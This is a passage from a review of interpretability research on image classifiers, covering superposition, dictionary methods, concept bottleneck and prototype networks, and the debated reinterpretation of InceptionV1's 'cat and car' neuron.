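*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why neurons might be special. Most layers replace each neuron's value with zero if it is negative. Suppose two neurons have sums of 3 and −3, which become 3 and 0. Turning the axes by 45 degrees before this step makes the sums about 4.2 and 0. Neither is negative, so the step changes nothing, and turning the axes back gives 3 and −3 again. The zeroing step therefore treats the neurons' own axes differently from all others, which encourages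 features to line up with them during training. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis, and they stress that this alignment is encouraged but not guaranteed.

The incentive doesn't always have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each neuron's activations during training. It was slightly more accurate than the standard version (50.5% against about 50.0%) but had far fewer detectors. They suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate easily during training. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many of their neurons are worth labelling.

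The rotation test is limited by Broden's vocabulary and, more seriously, by comparing neurons only with random directions. The 80% drop shows that neurons match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons do, but a well-chosen mixture might match them even better.

### Choosing the mixture

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for the best mixture for each concept. They mostly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and they used Broden's images, including the 682 concepts that have pixel outlines. The method keeps Network Dissection's threshold T_k for each neuron k, and predicts where the concept is from the neurons that are above their thresholds:

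M(x; w) = σ( Σ w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

Here A_k(x) is the neuron's activation map, and 1[…] equals 1 at positions where the neuron's activation exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. At each position, every active neuron adds its weight w_k to the total. The function σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1, and the method marks the concept wherever the result is above one half. The method learns the weights for "dog" from one set of images and tests them on another. Using a single neuron is the same as setting every weight but one to zero.

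The learned mixture did at least as well as the best single neuron for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the last. In a second task, deciding whether an image contains the concept, the figures ranged from 85% to 90%. These percentages are less informative than they look, because a mixture can always copy the best neuron and so does worse only if the program learns bad weights. Fong and Vedaldi found that this happened in the last layer, where the mixture did worse on the second task for 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 images to learn from.

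The number of neurons a concept needs is better evidence. Fong and Vedaldi kept only the neurons with the largest weights and relearned those weights. In the last layer, outlining worked best with about 8 neurons for materials and for parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Detecting whether a concept was present stopped improving at around 50 neurons for most types of concept. On many images of dogs and trains, the best single neuron missed the concept entirely (an IoU of zero), often because its activation never reached the threshold.

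The same neuron often served several concepts. One in the last layer, apparently a detector for the torsos of farm animals, helped to outline sheep, cows and horses. In the first layer, about 15% of the neurons were each the best single neuron for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing is unavoidable in that layer, because there are 682 concepts, an average of 10.7 per neuron. Fong and Vedaldi argue more generally that images contain far more kinds of thing than a layer has neurons, so the network must represent at least some of them with combinations of neurons.

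Net2Vec's results still leave some use for neuron labels. For 82% of the outlined concepts, last-layer neurons that matched the concept better on their own also tended to get larger weights in the mixture. A label such as "dog" can therefore identify one of the main contributors to the dog mixture, but it doesn't show how many others there are.

A more serious problem with the mixtures is that people supplied the concepts. If a program can find weights that pick out dogs, the layer contains information about dogs, but the network may never use that mixture. The weights also depend on the task. The mixture for outlining dogs most resembles the one for outlining cats, while the mixture for deciding whether an image contains a dog most resembles the one for muzzles. The same layer therefore has at least two "dog directions", and Net2Vec gives no reason to think that the network uses either of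 them.

### More features than neurons

The superposition hypothesis explains why a network would spread features over neurons even though the zeroing step favours one neuron per feature. A space with n axes can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have neurons. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because a feature that is present looks like a weak version of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, as a dog head is from most patches of a photograph.

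Their toy model compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants. Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature. Take three features and two neurons, set b to zero, and place the directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−½, √3/2),  w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

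Each direction has length 1, and any two have a dot product of −½. The reading for a feature is therefore its own strength minus half the strength of each of the others.

| Strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the feature is recovered perfectly. When two are present at full strength, each comes out at half strength. If one is at full strength and the other is weak, the weak one disappears. If all three are present at full strength, they cancel out completely.

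Suppose each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently and always at strength 1. A network that represents features 1 and 2 with one neuron each and leaves out feature 3 has an average squared error of 0.05. The triangle has an error of about 0.004, because two features are rarely present together. If each feature were present half the time, the triangle's error would be higher, about 0.56 compared with 0.50.

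Labelling these two neurons by their top inputs would identify features 1 and 2 but miss feature 3. The first neuron's activation is highest for feature 1 and the second's is highest for feature 2, while feature 3 makes both activations negative.

Elhage and colleagues trained such models with five features of unequal importance and two neurons. A model trained on features that were always present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then only 72 degrees apart, so a feature adds a positive amount to its neighbours' readings, and ReLU does not remove it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies this positive overlap as the harmful kind. The toy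 models reduce its effect with negative constants in b, which push small false readings below zero. Without ReLU, storing more features than there are neurons never helps the model.

The models also tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occur together and opposite directions to features that never do. If features that rarely occur together also share neurons in real networks, this might explain why InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

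However, Elhage and colleagues chose the features in the toy models themselves, and nobody has a list of the features in a photograph. They say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their preferred working definition of a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. That fits Cammarata's finding that larger versions of InceptionV1 have more specific neurons. But when Cammarata retrained a network of the original size, its last layer became readable without any extra neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason the old ones were hard to read. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites Lecomte and colleagues, who argue that polysemantic neurons can arise incidentally even when a network has room for one feature per neuron, so a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition.

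### Replacing the neurons with a dictionary

If features lie along unknown directions, researchers need a way to find them without naming concepts first. One option is to apply non-negative matrix factorisation to a table of activations, with a row for each image position and a column for each neuron. The method approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Each row is then approximately a sum of a few recurring patterns, which serve as the new units. Sparse autoencoders are similar but can have more units than the layer has neurons, which is necessary if the layer represents features in superposition.

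Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers. The autoencoder approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus λ times the total feature activity, and the second term pushes most features to zero for any given input. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image, favouring positions with large activations because most positions are dull background. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as the neurons they replaced.

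Gorton showed drawn arcs to both the ten curve-detecting neurons and the new features. The neurons, which had seemed to cover every orientation, had gaps between their preferred orientations, and some of the features filled them. The autoencoder also split a neuron in the second layer that researchers had been unable to classify into features for changes in brightness at various orientations, for colour contrast and for more complex edge patterns. It split a boundary detector that favoured fur on one side into one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur.

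These are good examples, partly because the drawn arcs test the curve features on images that contain only a curve. Gorton doesn't try to show that they are typical, though. Bozoukov (2025) has since extended the method to later layers in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, using a variant that keeps only a fixed number of features active at a time.

### Whose units are they?

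The objection to dictionaries is that the units may come from the method instead of the network. One of Gorton's own results shows how. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew. We would expect this if the double-curve feature was a mistake, but a larger λ favours simpler descriptions whether or not the network uses them, and nothing in the network specifies the right value of λ.

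The choice of neurons to train an autoencoder on also matters. In the later layers of the five, InceptionV1 runs filters of different sizes in parallel branches. Gorton at first trained the autoencoder for one layer on a single branch, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. In a later autoencoder trained on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated on that branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and many others seem to be spread across branches.

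In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built 28 edge filters that differed in only three ways: the fineness of the edge pattern each preferred, its angle, and which side was dark. They then used four standard methods to recover these properties from the filters' activations, and judged the results by looking at synthesised images. Independent component analysis found all three. Principal component analysis missed the angle, and non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding found none. All four methods analysed the same filters, so the differences came from the methods. On a real network, where the right answer isn't known in advance, nobody could have told from the output alone which method to believe.

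Scoring the units doesn't settle which ones to label, because the score may favour one method of finding them. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used an automatic measure of visual similarity to rate each direction in an early layer of a ResNet by how alike its top five images were. K-means, which sorts activations into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction, produced more coherent directions than the neurons. It also beat principal components, independent components, matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder. But K-means groups similar activations, so we would expect the top images for a cluster to look alike. The result shows that neurons are not the most coherent directions in that layer, but it is weaker evidence that the network uses the clusters.

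The most troubling result for dictionaries comes from language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. Another language model labelled each feature, and the researchers measured how well each label identified the text that activated its feature. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of the trained models were less tied to particular words. So some features did reflect training, but the usual scores didn't show which ones.

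The obvious next step would be to run the same control on image classifiers. Neuron labels have an advantage here because the network already computes the neurons, so nobody has to choose a λ or a number of clusters to obtain them.

### Neurons against principal components in AlexNet

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, used a simpler set of units, the principal components of a layer's activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as neurons. They compared these components with individual neurons in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

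Dey and colleagues measured completeness, the degree to which an explanation accounts for what the layer does, in two ways. One was the share of the layer's total variance that the k most variable neurons or components cover. In the first of AlexNet's fully connected layers, which follow the convolutional ones, they needed 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons to cover 80%. This comparison favours components by construction, since no other set of k perpendicular directions can cover more variance than the first k components. The size of the gap is still informative, because components would have no advantage if each neuron varied independently. A gap this large means that thousands of neurons vary together in a few dozen patterns.

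The other measure was ablation. They removed components or neurons one after another, again starting with the most variable, and tracked the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing the top components damaged accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons. This is better evidence, because principal components are defined without reference to accuracy. But removing a high-variance component takes away more of the layer's activity than removing one neuron, so we should expect some extra damage.

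For the user study, the researchers made a row of pictures for each component or neuron, showing what the network responds to at successive points along that direction. Each of the 22 participants saw the row in its correct order next to a shuffled copy and had to say which changed smoothly. On average, people did better with components than with neurons in every layer, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones. The task tested whether people could see a progression, but not whether they could name what was changing or predict a response to a new photograph, as a label should allow. The sample was also small next to the 481 people who took part in later experiments comparing neurons with dictionaries.

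Dey and colleagues limit their claim to AlexNet and suggest that it applies to "networks like AlexNet". AlexNet is a single design from 2012, and the number of readable neurons varies a good deal between architectures and training methods. Their strongest figure also comes from a fully connected layer, while most well-known labelled neurons are in convolutional layers.

Principal components would also be the wrong units if the superposition hypothesis is correct. They must be at right angles to each other, and there can be no more of them than there are neurons, so they could never recover three features from two neurons. In the triangle example, with three equally common and independent features, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction. The choice of axes would therefore be arbitrary, and principal component analysis would miss all three features unless an axis happened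 to fall on one of them.

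## The case for building readable models instead of explaining trained ones

Researchers disagree about whether to label neurons, dictionary features or principal components, but they all start with a finished network trained only to give correct scores. Other critics object to this starting point. Ordinary training does not favour a network whose neurons match lamps and dog heads over an equally accurate one whose neurons match nothing people have a word for, so any readable neurons are a by-product. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, AlexNet had many fewer detectors when trained with batch normalisation, but was no less accurate. The critics conclude that some readable neurons in one network are poor evidence about its other neurons, and worse evidence about other networks.

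That argument goes a little too far for early layers, where similar detectors recur across networks, but it is much harder to rebut for late layers.

### Explanations that need not match the model

Part of the dispute comes from the word "interpretable", which has several meanings. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes them. A model is simulatable if a person could work through all its calculations in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Its training is transparent if someone can prove, for instance, that it always arrives at the same solution. Post-hoc interpretation only has to give people useful information about a finished model, and may not show how the model works. Simple-looking models don't automatically do better on these tests. For example, a small neural network could be simulatable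 even though a linear model with thousands of inputs is not.

Neuron labels are meant to make a network decomposable, so that each part has an intuitive explanation. But researchers assign the labels after training, and a satisfying explanation is easier to produce than a true one. Lipton compares this with admissions officers who attribute their decisions to "leadership" when the real reason is discrimination. The curve detectors that researchers rebuilt by hand come close to real decomposability, but very few other labels have such evidence.

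Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against post-hoc explanation on the grounds that "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

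An explanation can also match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in her data, so an explanation that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, even though the model never uses race. She also discusses heat maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

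Rudin mainly criticizes explaining a model with a second model that imitates it. A neuron label isn't a model of that kind, but it can fail in the same way, by predicting a neuron's activations from something that merely accompanies what the neuron detects. A simplified description can be reliable about what it covers if someone has measured its error, and engineers routinely use such descriptions, so her argument that explanations must be wrong is weaker than it sounds.

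She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. A limited amount of data usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and she suspects that a large set of such models often includes a readable one. Her best evidence comes from tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Three rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. A single pixel has no such meaning, so for images the readable parts have to be created inside the network.

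### Pictures and hypotheses that could not fail

Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticise how researchers study neurons more than the idea of studying them. They think a striking picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is faithful, and they advise readers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. One of their examples, taken from Huszár, is a neuron that responds to random static. Each pixel of static varies independently around mid-grey, so the most probable image is plain grey. Actual static never looks like that, because in an image of 10,000 pixels, nearly every sample lies about √10,000 = 100 standard deviations from plain grey. If the neuron's activation follows the probability of the image, feature visualisation will produce a grey square, and anyone who labels the neuron from that picture will miss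 that it responds to static.

They also complain about hypotheses that no result could contradict, such as "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks work. Predicting that selective neurons exist is better, but finding them doesn't show that the network needs them. Their strong version predicts that switching off curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, and by more for the more selective neurons. It also names a rival. If the network relies on combinations of neurons, removing activity along a "curve" direction should do more damage than removing any single neuron. (Their own experiments had already made them doubt that neurons selective for one class matter much.)

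This criticism applies only partly to the better neuron studies. Bau and colleagues' rotation test and the CLIP team's test of a guess on new images could both have given the opposite result. But neither experiment tested whether the network depends on the neurons. Morcos and Leavitt add that many studies offer explanations meant for people without running controlled experiments with people.

By 2025 some critics thought the field had had enough time to show results. In the opinion article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) list methods that caused excitement but, in their view, did not hold up over time, starting with feature visualisation. They object that neurons often respond to several unrelated features, and that pictures nobody has hand-picked tend to be abstract and hard to match to a concept. They also argue that because the weights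 of a leading model fill terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

A model's size is a good reason to doubt that a paragraph can summarise it. It is a weaker objection to labelling one neuron, because that label isn't meant to describe the whole model. The objection that a neuron can respond to unrelated features also depends on the network, since Cammarata found the last layer of a retrained InceptionV1 readable. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons. This is still a way of inspecting networks after training, and they don't recommend building readable models.

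### Fixing the meaning of a unit during training

The most direct alternative is to decide what each neuron should mean and train it to mean that. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, take an ordinary network and shrink one layer until it has exactly one neuron per concept on a list that people have written. Each training image needs labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. The first part of the network, g, turns the image x into concept scores, and the second part, f, sees only those scores when it predicts the answer y. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

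Σ [ L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) ]

Here L is the error in the answer, Lⱼ is the error in concept j, cⱼ is the concept's true value, and λ sets the weight given to the concept errors. In sequential training, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from g's scores. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values and receives g's scores only when the network is in use.

Koh and colleagues tried this on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, which are graded for severity from 0 to 3, the jointly trained model was no less accurate than a standard network, with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.42 compared with 0.44. Both readable models were less accurate than the standard network on birds. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of images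 and the independent one 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

A user can also correct a concept score and see how the answer changes. Replacing two concept scores with a radiologist's values lowered the error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When the team gave each species one kind of background in training and another in testing, the standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%.

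Koh and colleagues also tested how well the same concepts could be recovered from a standard network after training. They predicted each bird attribute from a linear combination of the network's activations, and the predictions were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. This is the most direct evidence for the critics' opening argument, because the concepts matter to the task. But 91% accuracy still indicates that the network contained a lot of information about the concepts, even though it was trained without their labels. Many attributes are absent from most birds, however, which makes high accuracy easier to reach.

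*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes concept whitening, which assigns labels to directions inside an otherwise normal layer. During training, the method removes the correlations between the layer's dimensions. It then rotates the axes so that example images of a concept, such as beds, get their largest values along one chosen axis. Axes not assigned to a concept can represent whatever else the task needs.

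Prototype networks need no concept list. Rudin is one of the designers of ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained to tell bird species apart. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of numbers at each position. The network also stores ten prototypes per species, each a list of the same length. It measures the squared distance d² from every grid position to every prototype and converts it into a similarity:

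s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The tiny constant ε keeps s finite. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The network takes the highest similarity for each prototype and computes a weighted sum of these as the score for each species. In one example, a photograph had a similarity of 6.5 to the prototype for a red-bellied woodpecker's head and 4.4 to the one for its wing.

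Training begins by pulling parts of each image towards prototypes of the right species and away from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real training image of its species, and adjusts the weights of the last layer. The replacement step makes the prototypes readable, because a user can see the exact patch that the network compares with a new photograph. A neuron's top-activating images, by contrast, are not used in its calculation. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the matching standard networks, and it was higher with two of the six designs.

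### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

If a bottleneck neuron represents only "bone spurs", a model that predicts from that neuron alone should do no better than one given the true bone-spur value. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using bottlenecks of one concept at a time. The last column shows a predictor that receives the true concept values.

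| Concepts in the bottleneck | Joint | Sequential | Independent | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only concept 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Only concept 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

With only concept 10, the joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as with all ten concepts and far below what that concept alone allows. Its one neuron must have carried a good deal of other information about the knee. Researchers call this leakage.

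Margeloiu and colleagues thought independent training might avoid the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that training the concepts first, with no knowledge of the final task, does not prevent it. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to answer two questions, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". The right answer was always no, so it gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, given only the first network's two scores, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It could do this because the scores varied slightly from image to image, following broad differences in the shapes of the digits.

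One fix is to round each score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that on artificial data with deliberately useless concepts, rounding brought accuracy back to near 50%. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c), which is how much the unrounded scores ĉ reduce uncertainty about the answer y when the yes-or-no values c are already known. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal more than expected, because together they narrow down the kind of image.

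Concept whitening also leaked information between concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues aligned one axis with "is it a 1?" and another with "is it a 2?", and left the other axes unaligned. The model passed all three of the method's own purity checks, but they could still predict each of three concepts about digits from any axis. The checks can miss this leakage because they reduce each axis to one number per image, while later layers receive the axis's whole activation map. Axes can also depend on each other even when they are uncorrelated.

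*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes leakage as undermining the meaning of the concepts and the effect of correcting them. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is necessary because a list of concepts is rarely complete. For example, a model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales has to get that information some other way. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts, and models can be trained directly to meet these conditions.

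This is a sensible way to build a useful model, but it no longer guarantees, as originally promised, that the answer depends only on the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions even without leakage. But if there is no leakage, its user at least knows that nothing outside the list affected the answer.

### Prototypes that match the wrong places

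ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the image parts the network scores as similar also look similar to its user. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice and made the network match a picture of a bird's head to another bird's stomach. The network still predicted the species correctly. On 200 test images, they could move the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary place in 99.5% of cases for one network and 93% for another. Training against such alterations cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

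That result is not very surprising, because deliberate alterations fool most image classifiers. The other experiment is more worrying because the same problem could arise by accident when images come from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files. On test photographs compressed in the same pattern, the three networks were 80 to 82% accurate. On the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to a person, accuracy fell to between 45 and 50%. The networks had learned to use traces of compression, but a person could not tell this from the prototypes, which were pictures of bird parts. Compressing random training images largely restored accuracy, though it did not completely stabilise the similarities.

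Even without such faults, a prototype can be hard to read. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several patches for each prototype because a single patch doesn't reveal whether, for example, the shade of blue matters. A neuron whose top-activating images show baseballs is ambiguous in the same way. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) applies a separate explanation method to ProtoPNet's prototypes after training.

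Bottlenecks and prototype networks make the last step readable, from concepts or similarities to the answer. The layers that turn pixels into those concepts or similarities are as opaque as those in any other network. The label on a bottleneck neuron called "wing colour" therefore still needs testing, just like the label on a neuron in InceptionV1. There is more evidence for the bottleneck label from the start, because the designers trained the neuron on that concept and measured how often it was wrong.

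### Why people still inspect trained networks

Defenders of post-hoc study point out that most networks in use are not bottlenecks or prototype networks, and that their users want to know what those networks will do. Lipton counts it as an advantage that researchers can interpret an opaque model afterwards without losing accuracy. They also don't have to label concepts before training. Someone had to record 112 attributes for the birds before a bottleneck could learn them, and a list written in advance would leave out features nobody had thought of, such as the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

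The two approaches have also become harder to tell apart. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* explains that some newer bottlenecks start from a trained network and keep its weights fixed. A language model proposes the concepts, CLIP estimates how well each one fits each image, and a new layer learns to reproduce those estimates. This removes the need for hand labelling, but the concepts are only as reliable as CLIP's estimates.

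Readable models also need inspection. Margeloiu and colleagues used post-hoc heat maps to check their bottlenecks and found that the "wing pattern" concept responded to the whole bird, though they cautioned that the heat maps might be at fault. Rudin mentions a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the equipment and not the disease. She grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this.

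Developers can also inspect a network while they are still building it. A developer who discovers that a network relies on the word "portable" can crop the word out of the images, retrain the network and inspect it again. For most users this is more practical than Rudin's advice to start over with a readable design, although she aims that advice at high-stakes decisions, where the extra work is easier to justify. However, retraining may not remove the fault, and repeated training against one inspection method may only produce a network that passes that inspection. Concept whitening passed its own purity checks and still leaked, so a developer who retrains this way needs a separate test not used in the training.

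## The neuron that responded to cats and cars, and its reinterpretation

The most famous example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things is in a fairly late layer of InceptionV1. Researchers call it 4e:55 because it is neuron 55 in layer 4e. For years they described it as responding to cats and cars. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped make it famous, argued that it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common.

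### Cat faces, furry legs and shiny cars

The neuron's mixed behaviour came to light in 2017, when *Feature Visualization* used optimisation to produce several different images for a single neuron. For some neurons the images shared an idea, but for this one they showed two types of animal face and car bodies. *Feature Visualization* took this as a sign that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. It also warned that forcing the images to differ can add things that don't belong, such as eyes. Its appendix notes that many neurons in layer 4e react to multiple concepts, but that these are "usually still visually similar". That remark fits the later interpretation of 4e:55 better than the interpretation that became standard.

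In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The synthesised pictures contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which they took to be separate targets, "not some subtle shared feature". They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. They did not apply the term to a neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, because the two are obviously related. So whether a neuron is polysemantic depends partly on what a researcher counts as related.

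Polysemantic neurons were a serious problem for anyone trying to read a network's weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

The evidence for the first reading was reasonable. The program adds things to a synthesised picture because they raise the activation, so whiskers must have helped to excite the neuron. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard defence, which is that if the neuron detected some property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should activate it too. According to the article, researchers ran experiments like this on similar neurons and found that only cats and cars activated them. The logic is sound, but ruling out sleekness doesn't rule out every other property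 that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues relied on pictures for 4e:55, though they offered seven kinds of evidence for their curve detectors.

### A car among the dog neurons

Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that seemed to show how such mixtures arise. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. Its strongest connections to the next layer seemed to lead to several neurons that mainly detected dogs, rather than to another car neuron.

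The network had already learned a clean car neuron before mixing its output with something else, so the mixing was not just a sign that it had failed to separate cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues proposed that the network does this because it saves neurons, and they named the phenomenon superposition. The arrangement would work as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

If this explanation is right, one of these dog neurons could be active because the image contains either a dog or a car, and only the pattern across several of them would distinguish the two. Some later neuron should then have weights that pick out the car pattern, but Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination". The team published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of none found by anyone else.

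This argument is stronger than one based on pictures because it concerns the weights. It is still a claim that something doesn't exist, which is hard to establish in a network with thousands of neurons. A later layer might also use the pattern in a less tidy way than in the original explanation.

### How the cat and the car became a V

Cammarata attributes the earlier mistake to misleading pictures. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a long account of the essay in the Chinese trade press, describes how they misled researchers. The optimisation program raises the neuron's activation in any way it can, including by shortcuts. ImageNet contains a very large number of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appear in the synthesised images. A researcher who sees whiskers then concludes that the neuron detects animals, even if it responds mostly to the animal's outline.

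Cammarata's team changed the method in two ways. They tried to remove the shortcuts by adjusting the penalties so that the program had to excite the neuron along the paths that real photographs take through the network. They also studied what suppresses the neuron. The network replaces negative sums with zero, but the images with the most negative sums still show what counts, under the neuron's weights, as evidence against the thing it detects.

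The images that excited 4e:55 included pointed fox faces, flames, the noses of cars and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), another Chinese report on the essay, describes the shape as a sharp V that opens outwards, and adds that Cammarata examined the neuron's connections to earlier and later neurons.

The flames and water jets are the best evidence here, because they have no fur, eyes or metal. Foxes add little, since their faces look much like cats' faces. Furry legs, the third item on the original list, are less obviously a V, although a pair of spread legs might count as one. The new pictures also depend on penalties that people chose, as the old ones did. Someone who expects clean neurons is more likely to keep the settings that produce clean pictures.

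Cammarata's team also reinterpreted the dog neurons in the other example. Cammarata says the neurons' pictures all show dogs because the training data contains so many that the optimisation gets stuck producing them. His team used automated AI agents to trace how signals pass through the circuit and to switch parts of it off. They concluded that these neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly facing the camera. The car signal passes through them, picks up the information that the car is facing forwards, and continues to later circuits for both cars and dogs. Both sides agree that the car neuron feeds these neurons, but they disagree about whether later layers use them to recover a hidden car or to determine which way an object is facing.

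The images that excite 4e:55 fit both new descriptions, "V shape" and "symmetrical and facing forwards", about equally well. Cat faces and car fronts are symmetrical and usually face the camera, and many flames and fountains are symmetrical too. The images that suppress the neuron are more useful for choosing between the descriptions. Balls are highly symmetrical, yet they lower the neuron's sum, which favours "V shape".

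### Retraining the network

Even if Cammarata is right about both examples, they concern only a few neurons. The retraining experiments are meant to explain why the last layer of the original InceptionV1 is so hard to interpret. 雷峰网 reports an early estimate that people could interpret only 5% of the neurons in that layer.

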